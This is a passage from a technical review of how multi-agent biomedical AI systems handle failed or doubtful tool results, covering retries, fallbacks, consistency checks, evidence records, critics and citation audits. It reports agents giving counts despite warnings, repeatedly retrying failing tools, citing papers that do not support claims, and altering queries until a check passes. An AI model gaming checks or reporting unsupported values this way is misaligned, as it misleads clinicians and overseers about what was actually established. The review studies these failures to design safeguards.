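Two raters preferred the multi-agent answer in about two thirds of the pairs. In the 22 pairs where the answers were of similar length, one rater preferred it 59% of the time and the other 50%, so they may have been favoring longer answers. The authors and the raters all work for the company that developed the system, and the raters had no clinical training.

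### When a second agent adds information

A second agent is most useful if it can read the source itself. When Pitre and colleagues gave debating agents access to retrieved evidence, the failure rate on two sets of general-knowledge questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Assigning roles had no detectable effect. On medical exam questions, however, groups of agents with both textbook search and assigned roles scored 64%, while groups with neither scored 62% to 65%. Models can answer many exam questions without looking anything up, so access to the source should matter more for patient records than these results suggest.

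A second agent with access to the source can still miss an error if it searches the source in the same way as the first. In the amoxicillin case, a second subagent that searched under the same national code would get the same empty list, and the planner would have two reports of "no allergies". A subagent that fetched the whole allergy list would find the penicillin reaction. Using a different model might also help, but Pitre and colleagues tested mixed-model and single-model teams on different questions, so their results can't show whether it does.

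The second agent should also be required to say what it checked and where it disagrees. One of the audited reviews is a good example. The question was whether being in a helicopter makes it harder to place a breathing tube. An agent first answered no because the success rates did not differ significantly. On review, it noted that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two tubes placed in the oesophagus, and that speed mattered as well as success. It then correctly changed its answer to yes.

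The disagreement then has to survive the handoff. In the amoxicillin case, the harness could pass both searches to the planner in a form like this:

```json
{
  "question": "Is a penicillin allergy recorded?",
  "searches": [
    {
      "method": "national allergy code",
      "records_returned": 0,
      "answer": "none found"
    },
    {
      "method": "complete allergy list",
      "records_returned": 3,
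      "answer": "severe reaction to penicillin"
    }
  ],
  "agents_agree": false
}
```

If the planner counts votes, the two subagents tie, and a third that repeated the first search would create a majority for "none found". By comparing the methods instead, the planner can determine that the complete list includes what the code search missed, and it can open the penicillin entry to check.

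## When should the software retry, switch source or withhold a result?

The software should retry a failed call only if the fault may clear by itself. It should switch to another source only if that source can answer the same question, and it should withhold a value that a check has proved unreliable. Leaving these decisions to the agent works badly, because agents often repeat calls that can't succeed and report values despite a warning. Most of the evidence comes from general or synthetic tasks, but one study also tested agents on public biomedical databases.

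### A procedure for failed and doubtful results

Before a model sees a result, the harness can work through five steps:

1. Check the request, and return it to the subagent if a parameter, code or query is invalid.
2. Send the request, and classify any failure as transient, persistent or unsignalled.
3. Retry a transient failure a few times, with a longer wait each time.
4. If the failure remains, try an alternative that the developers named in advance.
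5. If that fails too, give the planner a structured record of the failure, without a value.

| Class | Typical signs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | Timeout, rate limit, overloaded server | Wait and retry; after the last retry, treat as persistent |
| Persistent | Rejected argument, missing permission, discontinued tool | Correct the request or use the alternative |
| Unsignalled | Success status, but the result fails a check | Withhold the value or attach a warning, then try another route |

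Ordinary code can sort most failures that produce an error message. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) matches each message to one of six categories, such as a timeout or a missing permission, and adds recovery instructions. If a failure produces no error message, the harness has to test the result.

### Checking the request

*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a system that checks queries to Europe PMC, a database of life-science papers, and rejects those with invalid field names or malformed combinations of AND, OR and NOT. If the check rejects every query, the system sends them all unchanged, so an overly strict check can't cancel the search. This is reasonable for a literature search, where a bad query does little harm, but stopping would be safer when the software is querying a patient's allergy record.

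If its relevance filters reject every paper, the same system returns them all anyway. A planner could then mistake irrelevant papers for evidence, as agents did in Chandradevan and colleagues' search experiment, so the system should note that none passed the filters.

When a request is rejected, the error also has to reach the model. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Errors* page, the model receives tool errors but not protocol errors. A subagent therefore can't correct an invalid argument if the server reports it as a protocol error.

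Format checks are useful for agents' outputs too. In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) attribute nearly 38% of task failures in production agent systems to parsing problems, such as malformed JSON or a missing field. A harness can detect these problems without a second model and request the output again.

### When does a retry help?

A timeout doesn't reveal whether the fault will clear, so the harness has to retry to find out. Suppose that a share t of such failures is transient and that each retry clears a transient fault with probability p. After n failed retries, the probability that the fault is persistent is

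P(persistent) = (1 − t) / ((1 − t) + t(1 − p)ⁿ)

If half of failures are transient and each retry has a 50% chance of clearing a transient failure, the probability that a failure is persistent rises from 50% to 67% after one failed retry and to 89% after three. A fourth retry would succeed about 6% of the time.

Transient faults may make up much less than half of failures. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) analysed problem reports from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Of the 13,824 failures they could classify, 91.3% were permanent, meaning they recurred until someone fixed the cause. Another 8.0% came and went, and 0.75% were transient. People seldom report an error that disappears on the second try, so the true share of transient failures is probably higher.

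The researchers then injected this mix of faults into 25 general tasks. Average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, with unfinished runs counted as zero. The researchers tested two open OpenAI models from 2025, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and the larger one did not keep a measurably greater share of its fault-free score. It finished 91.1% of its runs with faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller one, although its finished answers scored slightly higher. The results are too uncertain to rule out a modest effect of model size in either direction.

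The agents treated permanent failures as temporary. In the reasoning Iannillo and colleagues examined, the model never distinguished between the two. It usually guessed that a parameter was wrong and tried a small variation or a similar tool. In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and one agent retried 12 times.

#### Hidden failures survive a retry

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested recovery in *OrchestraBench* with a chain of calculations in which each step uses the previous result. They wrote five types of failure into the prompts of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, and ran each type 30 times. They then presented the same calculations as a loan application that passes through four officers.

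| Injected failure | Correct final answer, arithmetic | Correct final answer, loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous instruction | 30% | 40% |
| Polluted context | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting subagent outputs | 0% | 0% |
| Premature action | 0% | 0% |

In the arithmetic version, the agent recovered from every tool error by doing the calculation itself. It couldn't do this for most biomedical queries, because they ask for facts that can't be calculated, such as a patient's allergies. The loan version required the same arithmetic, but the agent recovered in only 21 of 30 runs, so a recovery rate measured on one task doesn't reliably predict the rate on another. The change for ambiguous instructions, from 9 runs to 12, could easily be due to chance.

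Retrying did not repair any of the three hidden failures. The fault remained in the agent's input, so retrying repeated the error and delayed its detection. In a further test, Chen and colleagues allowed an agent to correct failures other than tool errors. It recovered in 67% of runs when it also received the correct value from the previous step, and in 8% when it didn't. The agent needed a trustworthy value to compare with, and retrying doesn't provide one.

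The experiment's design partly explains the zeros, because an uncorrected wrong value must make every later step wrong. The experiment also used one model for every role, so it doesn't measure what separate subagents would do.

#### Some calls should never be repeated automatically

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested sending every call twice and keeping the second response. On a set of general tasks, this raised the success rate from 39.9% to 60.4% when a fault that returned no error affected only the first call. When the fault persisted, the success rate rose only from 25.6% to 27.0%.

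The second call also repeated bookings, payments and messages, an average of 2.36 times per run. A hospital's harness can safely repeat a search, but repeating a drug order could create two orders. The harness should retry such an order only if the server can recognise the duplicate.

### Matching the repair to the failure

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tests a harness that chooses a repair according to the type of failure. It waits and retries after a timeout, rewrites a rejected argument, fetches new data when its data are stale, and consults another source when two sources conflict. It tries these local repairs before making a new plan, and a fixed budget limits the number of attempts.

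The main test used 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools and visible faults, such as timeouts, malformed outputs and data that the system could recognise as stale. The harness completed 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for one that only retried and 93.8% for one that started again with a new plan. The gap was larger when each system had only one recovery attempt:

| Recovery attempts allowed | Retry only | New plan | Matched repair |
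|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.3% | 88.2% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 94.3% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

These conditions favour retries, because the program drew new random faults for each attempt, so a second try could succeed by chance. Retries would help much less if faults were as persistent as those in Iannillo and colleagues' reports.

The results were different when a tool returned a well-formed but incorrect value without an error. Systems without a verifier passed on such errors in 13.2% to 17.6% of completed outputs, and the matched-repair harness had the highest rate. With a verifier, the rate fell to 0%. However, the verifier used the benchmark's own criteria for a correct answer, which a hospital doesn't have. The result supports checking before recovery, but it doesn't measure how well a verifier would detect wrong values in practice.

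A small test with a live model adds little evidence. All three recovery methods succeeded in all 30 of their runs, and in a separate comparison, switching off the verifier led to one fewer success in 30 runs.

### How can software detect a wrong result that looks successful?

Dip and colleagues built a harness called SilentGuard that sends extra queries and checks whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a subagent asks a catalogue how many lung samples are tumours. If the database applies filters correctly, then

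N(lung and tumour) + N(lung and not tumour) = N(lung)

If 45 of 120 lung samples are tumours, the harness's tumour and non-tumour counts add up to the total (45 + 75 = 120). If the database ignores the tumour filter, all three queries return 120, and the counts no longer add up. The subagent's own response would contain only 120, which looks reasonable.

SilentGuard checks other kinds of result differently. For a list, it tests whether every record meets the filter and whether any record repeats. It can also change a filter's value and test whether the count changes. Because software can check parameters against the interface's published list, SilentGuard can also reject any that are missing from it.

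#### Why warned agents still answered

In the main experiment, agents counted records in a synthetic catalogue of 400 entries. Six types of fault could make the catalogue return a wrong count with a success status, and repeating the query returned the same wrong count. Dip and colleagues tested seven open models from 2024 to 2026 and three OpenAI models from 2026. The table gives the share of wrong answers in runs with a fault.

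| Response to a failed check | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning, with permission to say "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Count withheld | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

The open models detected the warnings but still gave a number, apparently because they were asked for one and weren't told they could decline. In a version that also showed them the numbers from the failed check, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

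Allowing the agents to decline reduced wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, though the rate still ranged from 0% to 59% among the open models. Sethi and colleagues' status line similarly reduced fabrication by giving the model a way to report failure. When agents could decline but had no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong, because the agents could not tell which counts were false.

#### When the harness withholds and when it warns

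A failed check may itself be mistaken, so SilentGuard estimates its false-alarm rate. For a rule learned from n correct responses, the estimate is

α = 1 / (n + 2)

The harness withholds the value if α is at most 1% and otherwise shows it with a warning. A learned rule needs at least 98 correct examples to meet that threshold. The harness treats an exact rule, such as the sum of the two counts, as having no false alarms. None of the learned rules in the experiments had enough examples, so the harness withheld values only after an exact check failed.

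The harness repeats a doubtful call once. If the result fails again, the harness removes the number and tells the agent to query differently or say that the count can't be determined. After rejecting two unverified answers, the harness itself replies that the count can't be determined.

Removing the number is important. The open models were wrong in 1.7% of runs when the harness removed it, but in 8.8% when the harness left it visible and refused to accept it as an answer. Many kept changing the query until a count passed the check, then reported that count even though it answered a different question.

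The rule for counts assumes that every record either meets a condition or doesn't, but patient records often break this assumption. If a patient's smoking status is missing, a database may count that patient as neither a smoker nor a non-smoker, and the check will raise a false alarm.

The rule would also miss the error in the amoxicillin case. Suppose the patient has three allergy entries, all under local codes. The search under the national code finds 0 and the opposite search finds 3, which add up to the correct total of 3. To catch the wrong code, the harness needs a control query across the whole hospital.

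### Tests on biomedical databases

Dip and colleagues sent queries with misnamed filters to 15 public research interfaces. Ten ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a success status. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned a count of 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. ClinicalTrials.gov and openFDA rejected the wrong names with an error.

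The open models then queried nine of these interfaces using documentation in which the researchers had changed one filter name. Four of the nine are biomedical:

| Database | Wrong answers, no check | Wrong answers, SilentGuard | Correct answers, SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| UniProt | 80% | 40% | 51% |
| Europe PMC | 91% | 51% | 26% |
| NCBI Gene | 86% | 57% | 29% |

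Almost all the improvement came from rejecting parameters outside the published list. With ChEMBL, the rejection included the correct name, so the agent could use it. In the other three databases, the filter belongs inside the search text, where this check can't detect it. Each figure is based on 35 runs.

Accurate documentation worked better than any of the checks. When the documentation gave the correct filter names, the agents correctly answered 92.1% of the questions on the nine interfaces without SilentGuard. Developers of biomedical systems should test their tool descriptions against the live database before they add safeguards for the agent.

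### What should a failure record contain?

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) explains that information about a failure reaches a model only as text in its conversation. The wording therefore affects what the model can do next, and the most useful thing to include seems to be a specific alternative. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, attached warnings to suspicious results and named tools that could help. Completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Removing the list of tools eliminated the gain, while extra diagnostic detail made no detectable difference.

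*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Agents that lacked a permission or reached a rate limit stopped without a repair in at least 89% of trials when the error message gave only the cause. For a missing permission, naming the login tool raised recovery to 53%, compared with 28% for a general request to re-authorize. But a wrong suggestion can hinder recovery. Deleting a terminal command from one message raised recovery by an average of 37.5 percentage points.

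In the amoxicillin case, the control query shows that the hospital uses the national code for no patient, so the harness classifies the empty result as an unsignalled failure. A retry would return the same result, so the harness requests the complete allergy list, the alternative named in advance. Suppose that this request times out three times. The planner would then receive this record:

```json
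{
  "question": "Is a penicillin allergy recorded?",
  "status": "failed",
  "value": null,
  "attempts": [
    {
      "source": "hospital allergy record",
      "query": "national penicillin allergy code",
      "tries": 1,
      "response": "success, 0 records",
      "failure": "unsignalled: hospital does not use this code"
    },
    {
      "source": "hospital allergy record",
      "query": "complete allergy list",
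      "tries": 3,
      "response": "timeout",
      "failure": "persistent after retries"
    }
  ],
  "fallback_used": null,
  "not_established": "that the patient has no allergy",
  "next_step": "ask the doctor to check the allergy record"
}
```

As with the report on a literature search, the harness should fill in the attempts from its own log. Because the value is null, the planner has no result to copy. The "not_established" field contains the conclusion the planner must not draw, and a boundary check can compare it with the planner's draft.

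### The risks of switching source

Switching to another source after a failure can introduce an error that goes unnoticed. Suppose a subagent can't reach Ensembl and queries NCBI for the same gene. Ensembl identifies the human gene TP53 as ENSG00000141510, while NCBI uses 7157, so the harness has to translate the identifier correctly. The databases may also use different releases, and the same position on chromosome 17 can refer to different bases in different versions of the human genome.

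Sources also differ in what they include. ClinicalTrials.gov lists trials that are still running or were never published, whereas PubMed mainly lists published papers. If the registry is down and the subagent searches PubMed instead, it can't conclude from an empty result that nobody has begun such a trial. Suresh Babu and Agrawal accept a substitute tool only if the meaning of its data, its access rights and its side effects are compatible with those of the original.

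*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers drug questions from selected sources and falls back on a web search when their evidence seems insufficient. It used the web for 894 of 3,772 evidence questions (23.7%). Those answers relied on less authoritative sources, cited primary sources less often and were less faithful to what they cited. The web search didn't necessarily cause the whole difference, because these were also the questions that the selected sources couldn't answer. Disabling web search slightly improved the citation scores but left those questions without a citation.

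A model's memory is a riskier substitute because it has no source, release or date. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, an agent denied access to a conference database answered from memory and still scored 9.4 out of 10. That score is weak evidence that memory would work for a question on current drug trials, where the facts may have changed since the model's training. Of the runs with faults, 6.0% produced a plausible answer without adequate tool evidence. Nearly as many runs without faults did the same, so a harness should check for such answers even when every tool works.

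The timing of a switch matters too. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), after an agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness disabled the search tool and directed the agent to a backup. When the original search recovered after five failures, Qwen3 models did worse with this rule than without it, though two other models did not.

A harness can also try to repair a result by calculating it another way. Dip and colleagues tested this on six types of fault they had not designed for. Automatic repair gave 79 correct and 102 wrong answers in 216 tasks, compared with 41 correct and 53 wrong when the harness withheld doubtful counts. The harness marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, so a user could not have told them from the correct ones.

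#### What the answer must disclose

When a fallback supplied part of an answer, the reader needs to know:

- which source failed, and how
- which source replaced it, with its release or date
- how the harness translated any identifiers
- which records the replacement may lack
- which statements depend on it

The tools have to supply details about their sources. In *Mozi* (2026), a drug discovery system, every retrieval tool returns identifiers, the name of the database and its version. When *BioInsight* (2026) can't retrieve a paper's details, it keeps the PubMed link and shows that the details are missing.

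A fallback source can be good enough for one conclusion but not for the opposite one. Suppose the hospital's live allergy record is down, but the harness can read a copy from last month. If the copy lists a severe penicillin reaction, the planner can advise against amoxicillin and give the copy's date. If it lists no allergies, the planner can't call amoxicillin safe, because someone may have recorded a reaction since then.

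### The cost of withholding too much

Withholding a result prevents a wrong answer but doesn't recover the correct one. In runs with a fault, SilentGuard reduced the open models' rate of correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, and 95.8% of answers with SilentGuard were that the count couldn't be determined. Without it, agents were sometimes correct because a fault happened to leave the count unchanged.

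The overall trade-off depends on how often faults occur. Dip and colleagues calculated what would happen if a quarter of tasks had a fault. Out of 100 questions, unguarded agents would answer 90 and get about 22 wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67 and get about two wrong. SilentGuard would therefore remove about 20 wrong answers but also lose about three correct ones.

The exchange was much worse for questions that asked for a list of records. With types of fault that the designers hadn't anticipated, wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists fell from 56.7% to 7.1%. Suppose a correct list is worth one point and a wrong list costs λ points. Withholding is better only if

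λ > (56.7 − 7.1) / (37.8 − 11.5) ≈ 1.9

A wrong list of patients with a dangerous allergy surely does more harm than withholding the list. This may not be true of a list of papers for a researcher to screen, so it could be better to show that list with a warning.

Asking the model to be cautious can reduce accuracy even more. When the three GPT-5.6 models had to run the consistency check themselves, they gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of runs with a fault. But their accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly declined to answer. When SilentGuard ran the check, accuracy on tasks without a fault was 98.1%.

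The harness can also withhold only the value that failed. If a doctor asks about a patient's allergies and kidney function and the allergy lookup times out, the harness should still return a valid kidney result, but not a recommendation that depends on both.

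## Which output checks have been tested in biomedical systems?

Developers have built many output checks into biomedical systems but have seldom tested one by removing it and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. There is useful evidence for two kinds of check. Giving a model its evidence in fixed-format records almost stopped it from adding proteins and links that the evidence didn't contain, and checking claims against gene databases slightly improved another system's answers. The evidence for critic models is weaker. A citation check that only confirms that a paper exists misses most citation errors.

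### Evidence records with a fixed format

A planner that receives prose has to work out which statements rest on evidence. BioInsight, which interprets the proteins associated with a disease, passes typed records, not prose, between its agents. These records have fixed fields, and the harness checks that every required field is present before another agent receives the record.

The user supplies the name of a disease and a table of proteins. One agent looks for pathways, sets of proteins that act together in a biological process, that are unusually common in the table. Another searches for papers, and a reasoning agent writes a note on each pathway. A shortened, invented note might look like this:

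```json
{
  "pathway_name": "Complement cascade",
  "disease_explanation": "May contribute to inflammation",
  "key_proteins": ["C3"],
  "uncertainty": "Exploratory: no relevant papers found",
  "citations": []
}
```

The system then produces a written report and an interactive dashboard. The dashboard takes its items from the records, so it can't show a pathway, protein or paper as supported if the records don't contain it.

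*BioInsight* also sets rules for missing or faulty evidence:

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| No pathway is statistically significant | Report that the evidence is insufficient |
| A significant pathway has little literature behind it | Keep it in the ranking, marked as exploratory |
| A drug database has no record of a protein | Draw no conclusion about treatment |
| The reasoning agent returns malformed output | Keep the raw text, then retry or leave it out of the report |
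| An outside database is unavailable | Use stored responses or a narrower search where possible |

The paper describes these rules but doesn't test them. It does test whether the records keep unsupported material out of the output. For five diseases, the researchers compiled the proteins, pathways, papers and links that the evidence contained. They compared BioInsight's dashboard with the work of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, which received either raw material or the same typed records. All the figures run from 0 to 1:

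| Output | Unsupported entities | Unsupported links | Pathways omitted | Citation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 report, raw material | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.5 dashboard, raw material | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 report, typed records | about 0 | about 0 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| BioInsight dashboard | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The third row shows that GPT-5.5 nearly stopped adding unsupported items once it had the records, so the benefit didn't depend on BioInsight's other agents. BioInsight omitted fewer pathways than GPT-5.5 did with the same records, but comparing a dashboard with a report may explain part of the difference. Even with BioInsight, some evidence never reached the user, including most of the citations.

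A second test removed both the separate search agent and the explicit reasoning stage. On four diseases, an automatic score for traceability fell by 0.5 to 1 point out of 5, and a score for biomedical validity fell by 1 to 1.5 points. Because both parts were removed together, the test can't isolate the effect of the search agent or the records.

Human experts were less favourable to BioInsight. The paper concludes that they preferred it for traceability, but on those four diseases they rated GPT-5.5 with search higher for traceability in three and equal in the fourth. They also rated GPT-5.5's biomedical validity higher in all four. BioInsight's agents ran on the older GPT-4o, which may account for some of this gap.

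#### A complete record can still hold weak evidence

A typed record guarantees that a claim has a source, but the source may not support the claim. BioInsight accepts papers as "validated evidence" on the basis of this score:

S = 0.45K + 0.35E + 0.20C

The system scores each paper on three terms. K measures how well the paper matches the disease and pathway keywords, E measures how similar its title and abstract are to the query, and C reflects how often other papers cite it. The system adjusts the score for the journal and keeps papers that reach 0.25. The formula doesn't measure what the paper found, so a well-known study that found no link between a pathway and a disease could score highly as evidence for that link.

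### Results in a database, with a summary for the agent

*El Agente Fármaco* (Müller, Ghazi Vakili and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug discovery system that stores full results in a database rather than in the conversation. The database holds every molecule, structure and measurement, along with the calculation that produced it. When a calculation finishes, the workflow gives the agent a short summary, and the agent can query the database for details.

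DeepEvidence's planner also starts from a summary, but a subagent writes that summary and chooses what to keep. In El Agente Fármaco, the underlying results remain available even if the summary omits them. Its query tool limits how many rows the agent sees, and it addresses the problem of partial data by reporting when it has cut a result short.

The system can still select the wrong data. Suppose the agent asks for the 50 molecules that bind most strongly to a protein. A language model turns this request into a database query, and the software checks that the query returned valid identifiers of the right kind. If the model sorted the molecules in the wrong direction, the query would return the 50 weakest binders, and their identifiers would still pass the check.

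Müller and colleagues compared El Agente Fármaco with plain tool calls and with the coding agent Codex on 22 tasks. All three used GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, and a newer model judged the results. El Agente Fármaco had the highest average score. The comparison tested the whole design, so it doesn't show how much the truncation warning or the stored history contributed.

*DrugCoding* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter check after each scientific calculation. Code confirms that the result has the right structure, concerns the right molecule or protein, contains the expected numbers and files, and came from the selected scientific model. A failed check stops the steps that depend on the result. If the necessary evidence remains unavailable, the system reports that the task is unresolved.

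DrugCoding scored 97.35% on a benchmark of 1,250 conversations. The benchmark compared the agent's tool calls with reference calls and didn't score the results of the calculations, so it doesn't measure how well the check works.

### Checking claims against gene databases

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, tested a system that looks up evidence for its own claims. Given a set of genes, GeneAgent names the biological process they share and explains their roles. It runs on GPT-4, with training data up to September 2021, and works in four stages:

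1. GPT-4 proposes a name and writes an explanation.
2. A verification agent turns the name into claims, such as "these genes take part in this signalling pathway". It uses the gene symbols to look up functions that human curators have recorded, and labels each claim supported, partially supported or refuted.
3. GeneAgent corrects the name and then checks the explanation in the same way, which tests the name a second time.
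4. It combines the verification reports into a final answer.

GeneAgent can draw on 18 databases. In the tests, the researchers kept it from verifying a gene set against the database the set came from, since it could otherwise have looked up the correct name.

The GeneAgent comparison isolates the effect of verification better than most, because GPT-4 was run with the same initial prompt both with and without verification. Across 1,106 gene sets, the average similarity between the proposed name and the correct one was about 0.69 without verification and 0.71 with it. The number of names with 100% similarity rose from 3 to 15. For a set correctly named "protein nuclear transport", GPT-4 without verification proposed "telomere maintenance and nuclear transport", while GeneAgent proposed "nucleocytoplasmic transport".

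The average gain was small partly because most claims passed. The agent examined 15,903 claims. It supported 84% of them, partially supported 1%, refuted 8% and gave no explicit verdict on 7%. Wang and colleagues count the last three groups as unsupported, so nearly half of the unsupported claims had no explicit verdict. GeneAgent revised its output for 703 of the 794 gene sets with at least one unsupported claim.

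Human annotators also reviewed 132 claims from ten gene sets and agreed with one another on 124 (93.9%). This agreement suggests that people can judge such claims consistently, but it does not measure the accuracy of GeneAgent's verdicts.

A database can only confirm what curators have already entered. Wang and colleagues note that researchers increasingly study gene sets that overlap little with known functions. For those sets, the database may contain no support for a true claim about a newly discovered function, and a verifier that treats missing support as refutation would delete the discovery. This is the empty-result problem again, now in the check itself. A safer rule would refute a claim only if a record contradicts it, and label other unsupported claims as unconfirmed.

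### Do critics help?

A critic is a model that reviews another model's work, either at intermediate steps or once at the end of a run, and may request changes. *Evaluating System Design Choices in Biomedical AI Agents*, a preliminary study from 2026, varied the critic in Biomni, the general biomedical agent that earlier served as a comparison for DeepEvidence. It also varied the tool retriever, a model that selects relevant tools and databases before the agent plans.

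The study tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from 2025, and six combinations of critic and retriever. It used 50 checked questions from BixBench, a collection of data analysis problems based on real studies. GPT-4.1 with the retriever and a critic at the end of the run did best, answering 60% of the questions correctly.

Fifty tasks are enough to identify a very poor design but not to rank similar ones. A score of 30 out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. Suppose that adding a critic corrected five answers and spoiled none, a gain of ten points. If the critic had no real effect, the chance that all five changes would go the same way is

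2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

The p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and a sixth correction would lower it to 0.031. The winning design's score also tends to overstate its true accuracy, because it is the highest of several noisy scores.

Some of Biomni's performance comes from the retriever. In *HeurekaBench* (2026), removing the retriever lowered the average correctness score with GPT-OSS-120B from 2.15 to 1.56 on a scale of 1 to 5. With a Qwen3 model, the score fell from 1.92 to 1.80, which is within the variation between runs. This test had only 12 questions.

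*BioVerge* (2025), which tests agents that propose biomedical hypotheses, gives some support for self-evaluation. An agent that evaluated and revised its hypotheses matched the expected relations better than one that only generated them. This doesn't establish that the evaluation step catches factual errors, because a hypothesis can match a known relation without being well argued.

Newer agents have scored far above 60%. In *BIORESEARCHER*, Kinas, Krawczyk and colleagues (2026) tested three on the same 50 questions, and all scored between 89% and 90%. One was their own system, BioResearcher, which has an elaborate critic. Several models draft the same section of a report, and the system extracts each claim with a supporting quotation and groups the claims by whether the models agree. The models then debate over several rounds, revising their positions until none disagrees and their average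 confidence is high enough, or until they reach the round limit.

Another of the three was Claude Code, a general coding agent that scored 90% without this procedure. The procedure could still be useful, because it is meant for long reports and the benchmark asks for short answers. Kinas and colleagues describe the procedure but don't test it separately. Its stopping rule may also be unreliable, since medical agents in earlier tests often agreed on a wrong answer with high confidence.

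### Checks in the harness, and abstention

*Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a planner with a research subagent, a coding subagent and a reporting subagent. The harness accepts a step only after several checks in code:

- Every file that the subagent mentions must exist.
- A claim based on a calculation must come with evidence that the code ran, or with quantitative results that fit the request.
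- An earlier result must come from the expected subagent and step and belong to the current plan, so that a result from an abandoned plan can't return unnoticed.
- The run can't count as complete if a required table or figure is missing.

These checks would catch the agent that promised to "continue automatically", but not Codex's table of wrongly counted spots.

The researchers removed several parts of the system and ran it on all 205 BixBench questions with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026:

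| Version | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 162 | 79.0% |
| Fixed plan, with no revision during the run | 148 | 72.2% |
| No bioinformatics procedures | 123 | 60.0% |
| No memory | 116 | 56.6% |
| No written procedures of any kind | 87 | 42.4% |

None of these versions tests the file and execution checks separately, so their effect has not been measured. The memory result is still relevant to handoffs because the memory stores exact inputs, numbers and file locations. The researchers suggest that without it, a later agent may have a record that an analysis was done but not of which samples it included, and may then repeat the analysis with different settings or report an approximate value.

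Bioinfoysis also abstains when it can't reliably access a specialised database or the required version. On 86 database questions from LAB-Bench 2, a collection of biology research tasks, it answered an average of 27.6% correctly across four models, compared with 3.1% for the models on their own. That gain comes mainly from access to the databases, and an abstention counts the same as an invented number in a plain accuracy score.

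The benchmark answers can be wrong. The Bioinfoysis team audited BixBench and revised 67 of its questions. They found that a file of chromosome lengths labelled as zebra finch was identical to the jackdaw file, so an analysis using both would combine two species without raising an error. A critic that steered an agent towards the published answers could sometimes make the agent's analysis worse.

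### A real PubMed number is not enough

A citation check can test whether the cited paper exists or whether it supports the claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) ran both checks on answers to unsolved biomedical research questions. Three open models from 2026, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, wrote the answers using ten biomedical search tools and produced 4,863 citations.

About 35 of the identifiers (0.7%) were fabricated. A language model then compared the title and abstract of each real source with the claim it was cited for. It rated 15.9% of the citations as not supporting the claim at all, while a second model from another company rated 10.6% that way. At these rates, a report with 40 such citations would contain about four to six that don't support their claims, and checking only that the sources exist would miss nearly all of them.

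In one answer about the safety of mRNA vaccines, a model wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%. This was roughly correct, and the model named the right trial. But the PubMed number it gave, 34407296, belongs to an eye study that doesn't mention vaccines, so readers could not have used it to verify the claim.

The rates differed greatly between models. According to the first judge, 13.1% of DeepSeek-V4's real citations were wrong, compared with 20.2% of Qwen3.6's and 56.7% of GLM-5.1's, although GLM-5.1 had only 97 real citations. Jeong detected no association between a wrong citation and how well grounded the rest of the answer was, so citations still need checking when the rest of the answer looks careful.

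The results of content checks depend heavily on how much support the judge requires. The first judge rated another 46.7% of the real citations as only partly supporting their claims. If a harness rejected those as well, it would reject 62.6% of all real citations. In a small check, reviewers without medical expertise flagged fewer wrong papers than the models did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reviewers' agreement with the models was 0.29 in one comparison and 0.51 in another, while the two models' agreement with each other was 0.755. The true error rate remains uncertain until medical experts review the citations.

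A judge that reads only the abstract can also err, because the relevant result may be in a table. Jeong repeated the check with the full text for 149 citations and got a similar rate, 16.1%. Even a perfect check of this kind would examine only the papers an answer cites, so it would pass an answer that correctly cites one favourable trial and omits three unfavourable ones.

A model's answers can also be an unreliable standard to check against. A language model wrote the benchmark's reference answers, and nearly all the PubMed IDs in them were real. But in a sample of about 360 citations, about 74% of the cited papers did not support the claim, so Jeong doesn't use these answers as a source of correct citations.

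### Time, false alarms and lost answers

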